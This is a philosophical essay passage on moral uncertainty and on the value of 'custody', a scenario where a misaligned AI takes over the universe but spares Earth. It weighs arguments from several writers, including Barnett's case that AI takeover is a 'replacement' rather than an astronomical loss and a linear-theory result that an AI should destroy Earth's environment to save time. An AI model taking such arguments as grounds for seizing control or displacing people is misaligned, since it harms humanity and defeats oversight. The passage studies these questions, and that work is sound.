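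Under Newberry and Ord's preferred voting rule, each option has a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has reason to offer the minority something, because the minority might win. To avoid choosing an option with little support, Newberry and Ord have the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins.

Suppose two thirds of the delegates represent a bounded theory and one third a linear one, and humanity has three strategies:

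| Strategy | Best future | Custody | Extinction | Value, linear | Value, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept custody | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5 × 10^-30 | 0.80 |
| Risk everything | 5% | 0% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Compromise | 4% | 92% | 4% | 0.04 | 0.78 |

The compromise achieves 80% of what the linear delegates could hope for and 97% of what the bounded delegates could. Both groups should prefer it to a lottery between accepting custody and risking everything. Maximising expected choiceworthiness does not select the compromise under the scales at either end of the earlier table. Accepting custody narrowly wins if the theories agree on the gap between extinction and the best future, while risking everything wins under pairwise comparison.

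The parliament's choice can depend on which options come up together. With three theories of equal weight, for example, two thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Deciding issues one at a time can also produce a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series. The delegates could avoid this by settling a whole lifetime's decisions at once, but nobody could work out in practice what they would agree to.

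### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the negotiation more precise with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. With two theories, we choose the option that maximises

*(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂*

Here u₁ and u₂ are the option's values on the two theories, d₁ and d₂ are the values if bargaining fails, and p₁ and p₂ are our credences. If failure gives each theory its lowest value among the three strategies, the compromise scores 0.28 and the best possible lottery between the other two strategies scores 0.16. Multiplying the linear values by 10^29 would raise every score by the same factor, so the compromise would still score highest.

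The result depends heavily on what happens if bargaining fails. If humanity would accept custody, the bounded theory assigns 0.80 to that fallback and slightly less to the compromise, so there is no deal and humanity stays on Earth. Theories don't literally negotiate, so no fact about the world determines which fallback is right.

The formula also gives different answers depending on how we group decisions. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny faces two choices: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She gives equal credence to total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters far more. If she applies the formula to each choice separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she applies it to both together, she should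 let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, following each theory on the choice that matters more under it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judge the approach inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, but say that the matter isn't clear-cut.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) offer a more natural starting point in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. Each theory has a representative who owns a share of our resources equal to our credence in the theory. The representatives can spend their shares freely or make deals with each other. A donor with two thirds of her credence in a bounded theory and one third in a linear one might spend two thirds of her budget on keeping Earth safe and one third on improving humanity's chance of getting the galaxies. She would change this split only if both representatives gained.

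In one of their examples, a donor is torn between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. Funding both causes would cancel out, so the theories' representatives agree to buy malaria nets instead. For the donor worried about custody, a similar deal might fund work to make AI less likely to be misaligned, since this protects both Earth and the galaxies.

These approaches are attractive for deciding what to do, and they explain why someone might care about the galaxies without staking everything on them. But they don't give a combined kept share, because a bargain selects a strategy from a particular set and doesn't measure how much value custody has.

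### Trading influence between universes

Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, noticed in 2014 that a moral parliament might give linear theories very little influence in a universe like ours. The argument starts from a time when we don't yet know whether the universe can support a finite amount of computation or vastly more. Delegates for a linear theory care almost entirely about the larger case, because it contains nearly all the possible value, while delegates for a bounded theory care about both cases roughly equally.

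Both groups therefore gain from a trade in which the linear delegates give up their votes if the universe turns out to be small and get extra votes if it turns out to be large. We now have good evidence that the reachable universe is finite and, although it is enormous compared with Earth, it is tiny compared with what people once thought possible. If we act as though the delegates made this trade, the bounded theories should therefore largely decide what we do, and we would treat a happy Earth as worth close to 0.8.

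Moorhouse and MacAskill mention this as one way to resist their conclusion that linear theories should have the most influence. Under this approach, the astronomical discoveries of the 1920s, which showed that the universe is larger than people had thought, would give linear theories more influence. That seems reasonable, and it is very different from the result of the method they reject. Linear theories have little influence here only because even 20 billion galaxies are far fewer than the linear delegates hoped for.

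The main difficulty is that nobody made the deal. A person who begins thinking about moral uncertainty today already knows roughly how large the affectable universe is, and it isn't obvious why a linear theory should lose influence because of a bargain its imaginary delegates would have accepted before they knew this. Dai restates the argument in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) and says that a total utilitarian may not accept it.

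The delegates could still make trades that depend on facts we don't yet know. For example, the number of galaxies within reach may have no fixed limit if dark energy fades. Linear delegates would give up influence in a universe with a limit for more influence in one without. Our judgment of custody would then depend partly on what the next galaxy surveys find about dark energy.

### Judging custody and choosing between actions

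People might want a combined number to say how bad custody would be, or to choose between actions that change the chances of custody, extinction and a great future.

A combined number can mislead people judging custody. Under each of the three theories, humanity loses either a fifth of the potential value or nearly all of it, and we are unsure which. On the simplest scale, the combined number is 0.53, which could be misread as a loss of about half. Someone living under custody would learn more about whether to mourn the lost galaxies from the separate answers and the credence behind each.

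Choices are different, because we have to act on one ranking of the options. With extinction at 0, the benefit of an action is

*benefit = (change in chance of a great future × G) + (change in chance of custody × C)*

where G and C are the combined values of a great future and of custody. Only the ratio C/G affects which action is best, and this ratio is the combined share.

Suppose one policy would move ten percentage points of probability from extinction to custody, by making a hostile AI more likely to spare Earth, and another would move one percentage point from custody to the best feasible future. The first policy is better if C/G is above 1/11, or about 0.09. It is clearly better when the theories are scaled to have the same gap between extinction and the best future, which makes C/G 0.53. It is worse when they are scaled to have equal variance, with a 0.01% chance of the best future.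 It is also worse in the pairwise calculation, by a factor of about 600 even with the placeholder of 10,000.

The chance of very bad outcomes can reverse these rankings. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safety-focused option with an upside-focused one. The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, 5% of a near-best future and 5% of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. We can value the near-best future and the dystopia at the best and worst figures in their three-theory table. On the simplest scale, the safety-focused option is worth 0.53 and the upside-focused option about −333, because the dystopia's value of −10,000 on the one-sided theory outweighs everything else. With pairwise comparison, the upside-focused option is worth about ten times as much as the safety-focused one. When Moorhouse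 and MacAskill equalise variance in their own calculation, the two options are nearly equal, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

Some choices don't require a common scale. If a policy leads to custody instead of extinction without making anything else worse, and the AI would use the galaxies in the same way whether or not it spared Earth, the policy is an improvement under all three theories. We need to compare the theories only when sparing Earth conflicts with another goal, such as improving our chance of keeping the galaxies.

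## The value of what the AI does with the rest of the universe

Under custody, the AI holds all but about 5 × 10^-30 of the resources, so what it does with them could easily matter more than anything people do on Earth. On a resource-linear theory, we can put both parts on one scale:

*total value = s + a × (1 − s)*

Here, s is Earth's share of the resources and a is the value efficiency of the AI's activities. If the AI uses the galaxies as well as anyone could, a is 1. If nothing it does matters morally, a is 0. If it does more harm than good, a is negative. The formula assumes that people use Earth as well as possible.

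The AI's part is worth more than Earth if a is above about 5 × 10^-30. If a is about −5 × 10^-30, the values of the two parts cancel, and custody has the same value as extinction.

For an Earth that keeps its present way of life, the thresholds are even closer to zero. Eight billion people living here for a billion years would live a total of 8 × 10^18 years. On the earlier figures for current hardware, a star like the Sun could power about 4 × 10^23 human-like minds at once, so an AI could produce the same amount of life with one such star in about ten minutes. That would match the value of all the human life on Earth if those minds lived as well as people do, or cancel it if their lives were as bad as people's lives were good.

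Let a be the fraction of the potential value of the rest of the universe that the AI realizes. Even if a is almost certainly zero, a small chance that it isn't can matter far more than Earth. A one-in-a-trillion chance that a is 0.01 has an expected value of 10^-14 of the universe's potential, which is 2 × 10^15 times as much as Earth is worth. Small chances that the AI does harm, which would make a negative, count in the same way. The expected value of leaving the rest to the AI therefore depends mainly on whether the probability-weighted average of a is positive or negative.

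Even the case for sparing Earth depends on a. At Greenblatt's upper limit, preserving Earth's environment delays the AI long enough that it loses a billionth of its resources. If a is above 5 × 10^-21, those resources would have produced more value than Earth contains. So if the AI's galaxies would be even slightly good, a linear theory implies that the AI should destroy Earth's environment to avoid the delay. Few people would accept this, and it counts against linear theories much as the gambles did.

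### What might fill the galaxies

The table gives some possible uses of the galaxies, with illustrative values of a.

| The AI fills the galaxies with | a | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Lifeless industry | 0 | 5 × 10^-30 |
| Minds that experience nothing | 0, if only experience matters | 5 × 10^-30 |
| Industry, with good lives on a millionth of the resources at a thousandth of the best efficiency | 10^-9 | 10^-9 |
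| The same, with equally bad lives | −10^-9 | −10^-9 |
| Whatever sound moral reflection recommends | Near 1 | Near 1 |

People usually imagine a misaligned AI filling the universe with lifeless industry, often by turning everything into paperclips. In Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip scenario, the AI's preferences grow out of its reward signal during training in ways its developers didn't intend, and the arrangement of matter that best satisfies them happens to be some tiny molecular shape. MacAskill groups misaligned takeover with human extinction as a future of roughly zero value. But a future worth a millionth of the best one would also count as roughly zero, even though it would be worth as much as 2 × 10^23 Earths.

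The AI might also build machines that plan, invent and trade but feel nothing. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, gives the example of an imaginary time machine that performs a random series of actions, then resets the world and tries again until the universe ends up full of paperclips. The history that survives would look brilliantly planned, with self-copying probes and strong defences, although the machine never thought. So steering the world doesn't logically require consciousness. But this is weak evidence about AIs that people could build, because such AIs have to steer by modelling the world and making plans.

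Minds that feel nothing might still have value. Matthew Barnett, who favours accelerating AI development, notes in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that preference utilitarians value satisfied preferences whether or not anyone feels satisfied. Soares himself thinks people might, on reflection, prefer a universe of unfeeling aliens with a rich history and a strange culture to an empty one.

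The value of a could be negative even if the AI weren't cruel. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour well, and an AI that built vast numbers of worker minds might give them something similar if that made them more effective. People running such a system might object to the suffering, but an AI indifferent to it would have no reason to stop. The amount of suffering depends partly on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If suffering requires an elaborate model of oneself, few of the AI's programs could suffer.

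A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* doubts that very intelligent minds would need anything as crude as pain, since they could see what would harm them. The commenter thinks fear and stress might still be useful, and also expects AIs to spend far more time producing things than consuming them. If so, the value of an AI civilisation would depend mostly on what the AIs experienced while working.

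The most hopeful case is that the AI works out what is valuable and pursues it. For an intelligent AI to do this, there would have to be moral truths that a very different mind could discover, and discovering them would have to change what it wanted. Soares denies that there are any such truths, and doubts that they would move us if there were. If a pile of sand on some planet happened to spell out goals in Morse code, we wouldn't adopt them for that reason. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is more hopeful about unaligned AI, also sees no law that more intelligent minds must be morally better.

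Moral realists may disagree, since AIs might converge on the right values. Even someone who gives this only a 1% chance should add about 0.01 to their average for a, which is far more than Earth could contribute.

### Soares's case for a wasteland

Soares and Rob Bensinger, who helped write up his views, sort futures into seven groups. The right-hand column adds rough corresponding values of a.

| Outcome | Description | a |
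|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the potential value | 0.95 or more |
| Weak utopia | At least as good as splendid but merely human civilisations everywhere | Below 0.95 |
| Pretty good | At least as good as ordinary, fairly happy lives everywhere | Perhaps 2 × 10^-8 or more |
| Conscious meh | Less good than that, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of experience | From 0 up to the level above |
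| Unconscious meh | The same, with little or no experience | From 0 up to the same level |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | Negative |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | Extremely negative |

The figure of 2 × 10^-8 comes from taking Dostoevsky's claim about his seizures literally. If he was right, a universe full of ordinary happy people would have a tiny fraction of the value of the best one, but it would still be worth about 3 × 10^21 perfectly used Earths. Much of what Soares calls "meh" would also be worth far more than Earth.

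He then ranks who might control the universe, from most to least valuable: humans with an aligned superintelligence, humans without one, a randomly chosen alien species, and a misaligned AI. He guesses that the value drops by a large factor at each step. By default he expects a misaligned AI to leave a wasteland of molecular shapes, and he gives almost no probability to strong dystopia in any of the four cases.

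Soares expects less value from an AI than from aliens because of how he thinks concern for others arises. In his account, our ancestors lived in groups where success depended on more than close relatives. They couldn't calculate exactly how much each act of kindness would help their own genes, and they built civilisations before natural selection had time to narrow their concern again. Some aliens might have a similar history. An AI's training selects for whatever makes it capable as quickly as possible, and Soares thinks the by-products are less likely to include anything we would value.

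In *Niceness is unnatural*, he adds that people benefit from real concern for others because others can often tell when it is faked. An AI in training might face no such test, or might pass it by pretending. But he allows that concern for others could be fairly easy to instil. An AI that had it might not share our taste in art or humour, but it would help people reach the stars and let them use a good share, so it would hardly confine humanity to Earth.

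Soares also answers the charge that wanting human values to prevail is parochial. He calls his outlook cosmopolitan, meaning that he wants strange minds to flourish too, and he would like humanity's descendants to have values that would baffle him. But a cosmopolitan still considers some goals better than others, and prefers a galaxy full of peculiar, friendly aliens to one full of paperclips, a preference an AI may not have.

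He thinks consciousness, too, is a fairly accidental product of our evolution. He is about 90% confident that if people made hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% would be conscious, though he calls this an off-the-cuff number that may be too extreme. If consciousness were common, he would expect more good outcomes from misaligned AI.

Soares's estimate still leaves a 10% chance that consciousness is more common. If a averaged even a billionth in those cases and zero in the others, the overall average would be 10^-10, or 2 × 10^19 Earths. His argument therefore gives strong reasons to prefer an aligned AI but doesn't make Earth the main part of custody's value.

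### Christiano on good successors

In 2018 Christiano argued that handing the universe to an unaligned AI might be a reasonable fallback if alignment proved too hard, an argument that *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* later examined. Forced to guess, Christiano said that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the expected value lost by building it, but that more thought could change his estimate to 0% or to above 90%. If an aligned AI would have led to a future worth 0.4, his guess puts the average value of a at about 0.1.

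He calls an AI a good successor if handing it control is better than a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0, the AI's future must be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI's. An AI's future could be worth a billionth of that and still make Earth's contribution negligible.

Christiano distinguishes whether an AI's own welfare matters from whether its goals are worth achieving. An AI might be conscious and deserve kind treatment but want something worthless. The long-run future depends mostly on the AI's goals, which determine what it builds across billions of galaxies. He worries that compassionate people will confuse the two questions, and that their concern for AIs' welfare will lead them to approve of whatever AIs choose to do.

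Christiano thinks comparing AIs to companies is just as accurate as the common comparison to children, who may grow up strange but whose lives we still value. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe, maximising some goal that evolved from profit, and it isn't obvious that this would have any value. It might also be better than people at seeming human, so anyone who doubted its worth would look like a monster.

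His argument that some unaligned AIs would be good successors starts from the golden rule. If people of one country shouldn't ruin those of another for their own advantage, perhaps humanity shouldn't do it to aliens, or to AIs that resemble them. To make this more precise, he describes a deliberately impractical way of building an AI:

1. Simulate a planet like Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours.
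2. Test whether its members would do the same for another simulated civilisation when the alternative was a risk of extinction.
3. If they would, show them the real world and give them control of it.

If every civilisation followed this plan, each would give up its own world and receive another. Christiano thinks this exchange would be much better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction. The test prevents civilisations that refuse to hand over control from receiving a world without giving one up. The simulated civilisation isn't aligned with us, since nobody designed it to do what we want, but its future might be about as good as ours.

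Some commenters objected that the test requires predicting what the simulated people would do in a world with a computer large enough to run their own simulations, and that simulating that world exactly would take too much computing power. Christiano thought that smaller simulations and experiments would often be enough. Other commenters said that we would accept such successors only because we expected them to have values much like ours, so the example is a loose kind of alignment.

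The example shows that a can be high for a carefully chosen unaligned AI. Under custody, nobody chose the AI and it took power against its developers' intentions, so the argument doesn't show that it resembles the civilisations that passed the test. Christiano strongly prefers an aligned AI, because it would let people keep thinking before they made an irreversible choice.

### Barnett's case for AI minds

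Barnett doubts that alignment makes much difference to a total utilitarian. Utilitarians count everyone's wellbeing equally, and an AI civilisation would satisfy its members' preferences whether or not those preferences resembled ours. Barnett doesn't see a person's desire for a luxury watch as much nobler than an AI's desire for a paperclip. If the AI is conscious and enjoys making paperclips, a utilitarian would value its enjoyment, though not the paperclips themselves.

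This value depends on whether AIs would be conscious, and Barnett thinks they probably would be. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, although our last common ancestor with them was a simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. He argues that if consciousness evolved twice in such different nervous systems, it is unlikely to be a rare accident. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a system processes information, which a computer could copy. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mind is conscious of whatever information it makes available to all its parts at once.

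Soares can reply that octopuses and humans are both products of evolution, so their resemblance shows little about machines that people train for other purposes. Someone who thinks consciousness is separate from the ability to achieve goals will also ask why the part of the mind that AI developers copy should include consciousness. The disagreement is hard to settle without a much better theory of consciousness.

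Barnett also argues that unaligned AIs wouldn't have random goals. Developers train them largely on human writing, so they would probably acquire human concepts of what is good, even if their preferences didn't match ours. He grants that an AI can understand human values without sharing them. But most people aren't utilitarians either, so he thinks AIs could care more about total wellbeing than people do.

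Barnett (2026) argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that an asteroid that killed everyone might leave the galaxies empty forever, while AIs that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation and settle them. He therefore calls AI takeover a catastrophe of "replacement", which would be terrible for the eight billion people alive at the time but not a loss on the scale described in Bostrom's astronomical waste argument. Bostrom has warned of a technologically advanced world with nobody left to enjoy it, "a Disneyland without children". Barnett answers that this fear assumes without justification that biological brains have something sophisticated computers would lack.

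One commenter replied that the argument works only if the AI's civilisation would be worth almost exactly as much as ours. Bostrom's lower estimate for the future was 10^23 lives, so even a difference of one part in 10^13 amounts to ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. But Barnett needs only to be unsure which future would be better, so that the possible gains and losses roughly balance. His argument therefore depends on whether we have any reason to expect one to be better than the other.

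### Value by accident and value on purpose

In the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Greenblatt and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argue that we do have a reason. Greenblatt points out that a computer designed to maximize value could produce far more of it per unit of computation than one that did useful work and happened to be conscious. Most of the value in any future would therefore come from whoever was deliberately trying to create it, even if they held only a small share of the resources. He expects people who reflect carefully to converge on values closer to his own than an AI's would be.

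Barnett sees no reason why deliberate altruism should produce more value than self-interest. In his view, an AI that gives itself an intensely happy life adds as much value as one that creates an equally happy AI. Greenblatt answers that selfish beings would have little reason to create others, so all those resources might benefit very few beings. He also thinks that current training methods are more likely to give AIs preferences about outcomes in the world than about their own experiences.

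Shah offers a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible values, and humanity holds a random thousand of them, including Shah's own. An AI aligned with humanity would give Shah's values a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI holds a random set of S values:

*expected weight = (S / 1,000,000) × (1 / S) = 1 / 1,000,000*

For Shah, the expected value of the outcome is the chance that the AI's set of values includes Shah's, multiplied by their weight if it does. Choosing a new set of values at random therefore reduces this expected value by a factor of a thousand, however many values the AI has. The same result holds for utilitarianism.

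Barnett objected that human generations also replace each other and change their values. Shah agreed that this could be bad, but expected to have more in common with future people than with unaligned AIs, because future people would share more of his background. The model supports this preference but can't show that the real loss is a factor of a thousand. If AIs learn most of their moral concepts from us, their values aren't a random sample drawn independently of ours, and the loss could be much smaller.

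These replies are strong arguments for alignment, but much weaker arguments that Earth's contribution matters. If the AI devoted a millionth of the galaxies to utilitarian values and used the rest for nothing good or bad, a would be 10^-6, or 2 × 10^23 Earths. Value the AI created by accident could also outweigh Earth's. Suppose the AI's workers had lives that were good on balance but produced only a billionth as much value per unit of energy as minds designed for happiness. Greenblatt could reasonably dismiss that value beside the best feasible future, but it would still be 2 × 10^20 times Earth's contribution.

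### Whether a living Earth is good news

If an AI spares humanity, how strongly this suggests that it will treat other minds well depends on why it did so. An AI that keeps people alive because it might trade with aliens, or because it fears that someone is testing it, would do so however it felt about other minds. An AI that spares humans because it cares about them slightly may also care slightly about the minds it creates.

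An AI's concern for others could be real but narrow. Replying to Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano agreed that broad concern for other minds doesn't come for free, but argued that whether an AI would care too little about humans to keep them alive is a separate question. By kindness he means respect for the preferences of weak agents that already exist. An AI with that attitude might never create a happy mind, because minds that don't exist yet have no preferences to respect. It would have more reason to avoid making its workers miserable, since once they existed they would be weak agents too. If an AI spared Earth for this reason, that would therefore be better evidence that a isn't negative than that a is large.

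An AI that valued only humans could take good care of Earth and still be indifferent to the suffering of anyone else, including its own programs.

Suppose, for example, that one misaligned AI in ten has slight concern for minds in general, two in ten care only about humans, and seven in ten care about neither. AIs in the first two groups spare Earth 90% of the time, and the rest spare it 30% of the time, for trade or out of caution. Learning that the AI has spared Earth then raises the chance that it has general concern from 10% to 19%. If a is 10^-9 when the AI has general concern and zero otherwise, the average a rises by about 9 × 10^-11. On a linear theory, that increase is worth almost 2 × 10^19 times as much as Earth itself.

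Soares notes that aliens with more in common with us could produce worse outcomes as well as better ones, because they are more likely to fill the universe with experience of some kind. He guesses that overlap with our values helps on average. Similarly, an AI human enough to want people around might be more likely to create conscious minds, but it might not treat them well.

Sparing Earth doesn't in itself improve what the AI does with the other galaxies. If people bargain for their survival, the AI spares them because of the bargain, and its attitude to other minds stays the same. Training AIs to care about weak agents in general could change both whether the AI spares people and how it treats other minds.

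### An AI civilisation as humanity's successor

Bostrom originally defined existential risk in terms of the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and an AI built on Earth seems to fit that description. If the AI created a magnificent civilisation, that potential would arguably be fulfilled. Ord's definition refers to humanity's potential, so whether it would be fulfilled depends on whether the AI's achievements count as humanity's.

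In a footnote to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov defines the future of humanity as all later minds and developments that originate in present civilisation, even if few or none are biologically human. He excludes sufficiently alien AIs unless those within humanity's future would, on reflection, endorse them as a good part of it.

Barnett calls it speciesist to value humanity's survival apart from the wellbeing of individuals. The test is less biased towards our species than it may appear, because Nesov's definition doesn't require anyone to be human. People could endorse digital descendants, or AIs with very unfamiliar lives, if they came to understand them. The test also excludes some successors that a utilitarian would welcome. If the AI filled the galaxies with blissful minds that people on Earth found pointless, a hedonistic utilitarian would set *a* close to 1, but by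 the test humanity's future would have shrunk to a single planet.

Custody has an advantage over extinction because people would still be around to judge what the AI does with the rest of the universe, though they might never be able to judge it well. With so little matter, their minds couldn't grow as large as the AI's, and everything they knew about distant galaxies might come from the AI. It could easily persuade them to approve. Approval gained that way wouldn't be the reflective endorsement that Nesov requires, though people on Earth might be unable to tell the difference.

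A very unequal division of resources needn't conflict with anyone's considered values. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise in which humans get 0.01% of resources and the other 99.99% go to minds that are superhumanly good at turning resources into wellbeing. If value scales linearly with resources, this is almost as good as giving those minds everything, and humans would still have two million galaxies. If people would freely choose such a division, then the main problem with custody is that humans had no say in who would get the other galaxies or what they would do, rather than the size of their share.

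### If value levels off

On a bounded theory, a good AI civilisation can add little value if a happy Earth is already close to the ceiling, but a bad one can cancel all of Earth's value. The table gives the total value of custody if people use Earth perfectly. It assumes that the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, that value follows the earlier exponential formula with k equal to a third of an Earth, and that bad things follow the same formula with the sign reversed.

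| What the AI does with the rest | Joint counting | Separate counting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing of moral value | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Good lives on a billionth of its resources | 1 | 1 |
| One Earth's worth of bad lives | 0 | 0 |
| Good lives nearly everywhere, and one Earth's worth of bad lives | 1 | 0.05 |
| Bad lives on a billionth of its resources | −1 | −0.05 |

If a theory sets no lower limit on value, the bottom row falls to about −6 × 10^20 on either method. Someone who holds such a theory should worry far more about whether the AI will create suffering than about whether it will let people have more than Earth.

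A low ceiling on value also makes human survival less important if the AI's minds have good lives. One Earth's worth of good lives among AIs would achieve 0.95 of the maximum value even if the takeover killed everyone, and sparing Earth as well would raise this only to 0.998. The AI needs a value efficiency of only about 5 × 10^-30 to produce one Earth's worth of good lives, the same threshold above which its galaxies outweigh Earth on a linear theory.

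On an average view, the AI's minds would usually far outweigh Earth's population in the average, just as a large alien civilisation would. On the Saturation View, happy AI minds would add far more value if they were varied than if they were copies of one another.

These results change if the ceiling applies only to what humans themselves do. A happy Earth would then be worth 0.95 whatever the AI did elsewhere. But if the theory caps the difference humanity makes to the universe, the AI's actions seem to count, because people built the AI. Suffering in distant galaxies would then be part of that difference, even if nobody on Earth ever learned of it.

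## How good a human-run universe would have been

An AI that takes the galaxies deprives humanity of whatever people would have done with them, which may be much less than the best they could have done. The kept share compares Earth with the best feasible future. To compare Earth with the future people would probably have made, we divide by that future's expected value, h:

*share of the expected human future = kept share / h*

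William MacAskill estimates that a human-run universe would achieve 5–10% of its potential value (h), assuming that humanity survives and stays in control. Earth's share is therefore 10 to 20 times larger when measured against the value of a human-run universe instead of the universe's full potential.

The best feasible future is the right baseline for measuring how much of humanity's potential survives, but the expected future is a better baseline for measuring the loss from a takeover, since that is what the takeover replaces. In MacAskill's illustrative case, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding both extinction and permanent disempowerment, and a future that avoids both is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing the 20% risk would add only 2% of the best feasible value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%.

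### How a good future can lose most of its value

Moorhouse and MacAskill's model for Forethought treats the value of a future as a product of independent factors:

*V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N*

Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. Because the factors are independent, the average of V is 0.5^N. With five factors, that is 1/32, or about 0.03.

| Future, with five factors | V | Relative to the best feasible future |
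|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Average | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 0.05 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 1 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future in this example, although they define it as the 99.99th. If the 99.99th is used instead, the average future is worth about 5% of the best feasible one, and only about one future in 160 is worth at least half as much as the best feasible one.

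When a future's value is the product of its scores, one very low score makes the whole value low. For example, the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

People could get a factor badly wrong without noticing. If they own digital minds as they own software today, most minds in the universe might live far worse than they could. If digital minds get the vote, they will soon outnumber everyone else and control society, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. People might fill the galaxies with blissful minds that have no friendships or achievements, even though these matter, or with rich and varied lives when only bliss matters. They might also discount the future merely because it comes later. At 2% a year, someone in 2100 would give all the years after 2250 combined about as much weight as the next two and a half years.

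The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If the factors rose and fell together, because a society that reasons well about one question reasons well about the others, the average with five factors would be 1/6 rather than 1/32. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response on the EA Forum, suggests that there could be hundreds of factors, making the average future worth perhaps 10^-20 of a near-best one. But with that many factors, the best feasible future would also get a lot wrong, and the average future is never worth much less than a thousandth of the best feasible one, however many factors there are.

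A more serious objection in the same response is that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures worse than extinction, such as one in which people spread suffering wildlife across the universe. If the future's expected value is otherwise 0.05, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best future is worth 1, a 5% chance of a future worth −1 would cancel it.

### Why ordinary good uses may achieve little

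On a resource-linear theory, a human-run universe has to use nearly all its resources extremely well to come close to the best possible outcome. A universe with free and happy people in every galaxy might still achieve very little of the possible value if the best use of resources is thousands or millions of times better than a typical good one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect value efficiency to be about that uneven. A few people are far richer than the rest, a few cities are far larger, and a few scientific papers are cited far more often. Some health programmes also do far more good per dollar than most. The intensity of experiences may be similarly uneven. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second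 most intense. The survey result is suggestive, but a factor of two is far smaller than a factor of a million, and human brains may be a poor guide to what other minds could feel.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that even uncertainty about this should make us expect a very uneven distribution. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the best use is twice as good as an ordinary good one, and a 10% chance that it is a million times as good. If we fix the value of the ordinary use at 1, the best use has an expected value of about 100,000, and the ordinary use seems almost worthless beside it. But if we fix the value of the best use at 1, the ordinary use has an expected value of 0.45. The result depends on which value we fix, which is the same problem of scale that arises when comparing moral theories, so the argument seems less robust than they suggest.

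### Whether people would agree on what is good

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether people could reach a near-best future by aiming for it, as engineers built an aeroplane even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one. People would be most likely to succeed if nearly everyone with power came to hold the right moral view and wanted to act on it.

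They doubt this will happen. People now agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom partly because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of them, someone who values bliss and someone who values satisfied preferences will want to create very different lives. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and as they do more, small differences between their views could grow into large ones.

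Past moral progress is only weak evidence of future agreement, because people who grew up with modern values naturally think history moved in the right direction. Many reforms also happened because mistreated people protested. Chickens can't protest, and people could design digital minds that never complain.

AI advisers could correct factual errors and bad reasoning. But people might choose advisers that accept their existing ideology, as politicians do now, or ignore the advice. Great wealth might make people more generous, since most people want only so much for themselves. But billionaires' giving provides little evidence of this so far. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year. Some selfish desires might also have no limit, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival.

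The difficulty exists whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people don't care about them once they learn them, or prefer not to learn them. If there aren't, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same moral views. Even two classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

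### Trade between moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade, which could work even if only a minority holds the right view. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a few are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the utilitarians, and both groups would get nearly everything they want. Groups could also use the same resources to serve different values. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might create minds that have both.

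Custody makes the first of these trades impossible. The majority may still get most of what it wanted on Earth, but the utilitarians get almost nothing.

Trade helps least when several groups have linear preferences, because each wants all the galaxies for a different purpose. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. Suppose one person in 1,000 is an altruist and everyone starts with equal resources. If people with linear preferences end up with nearly all the galaxies, altruists would hold about one galaxy in 100. Altruists would probably disagree with each other too, so the share used according to the right view could be much smaller.

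Threats could destroy much of what trade gains. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care hand over resources. If suffering counts for more than happiness, or if bad things count separately from good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the value in the universe. Trade also depends on power being spread widely enough that someone with the right view has some. Even then, a majority could ban whatever the minority values most.

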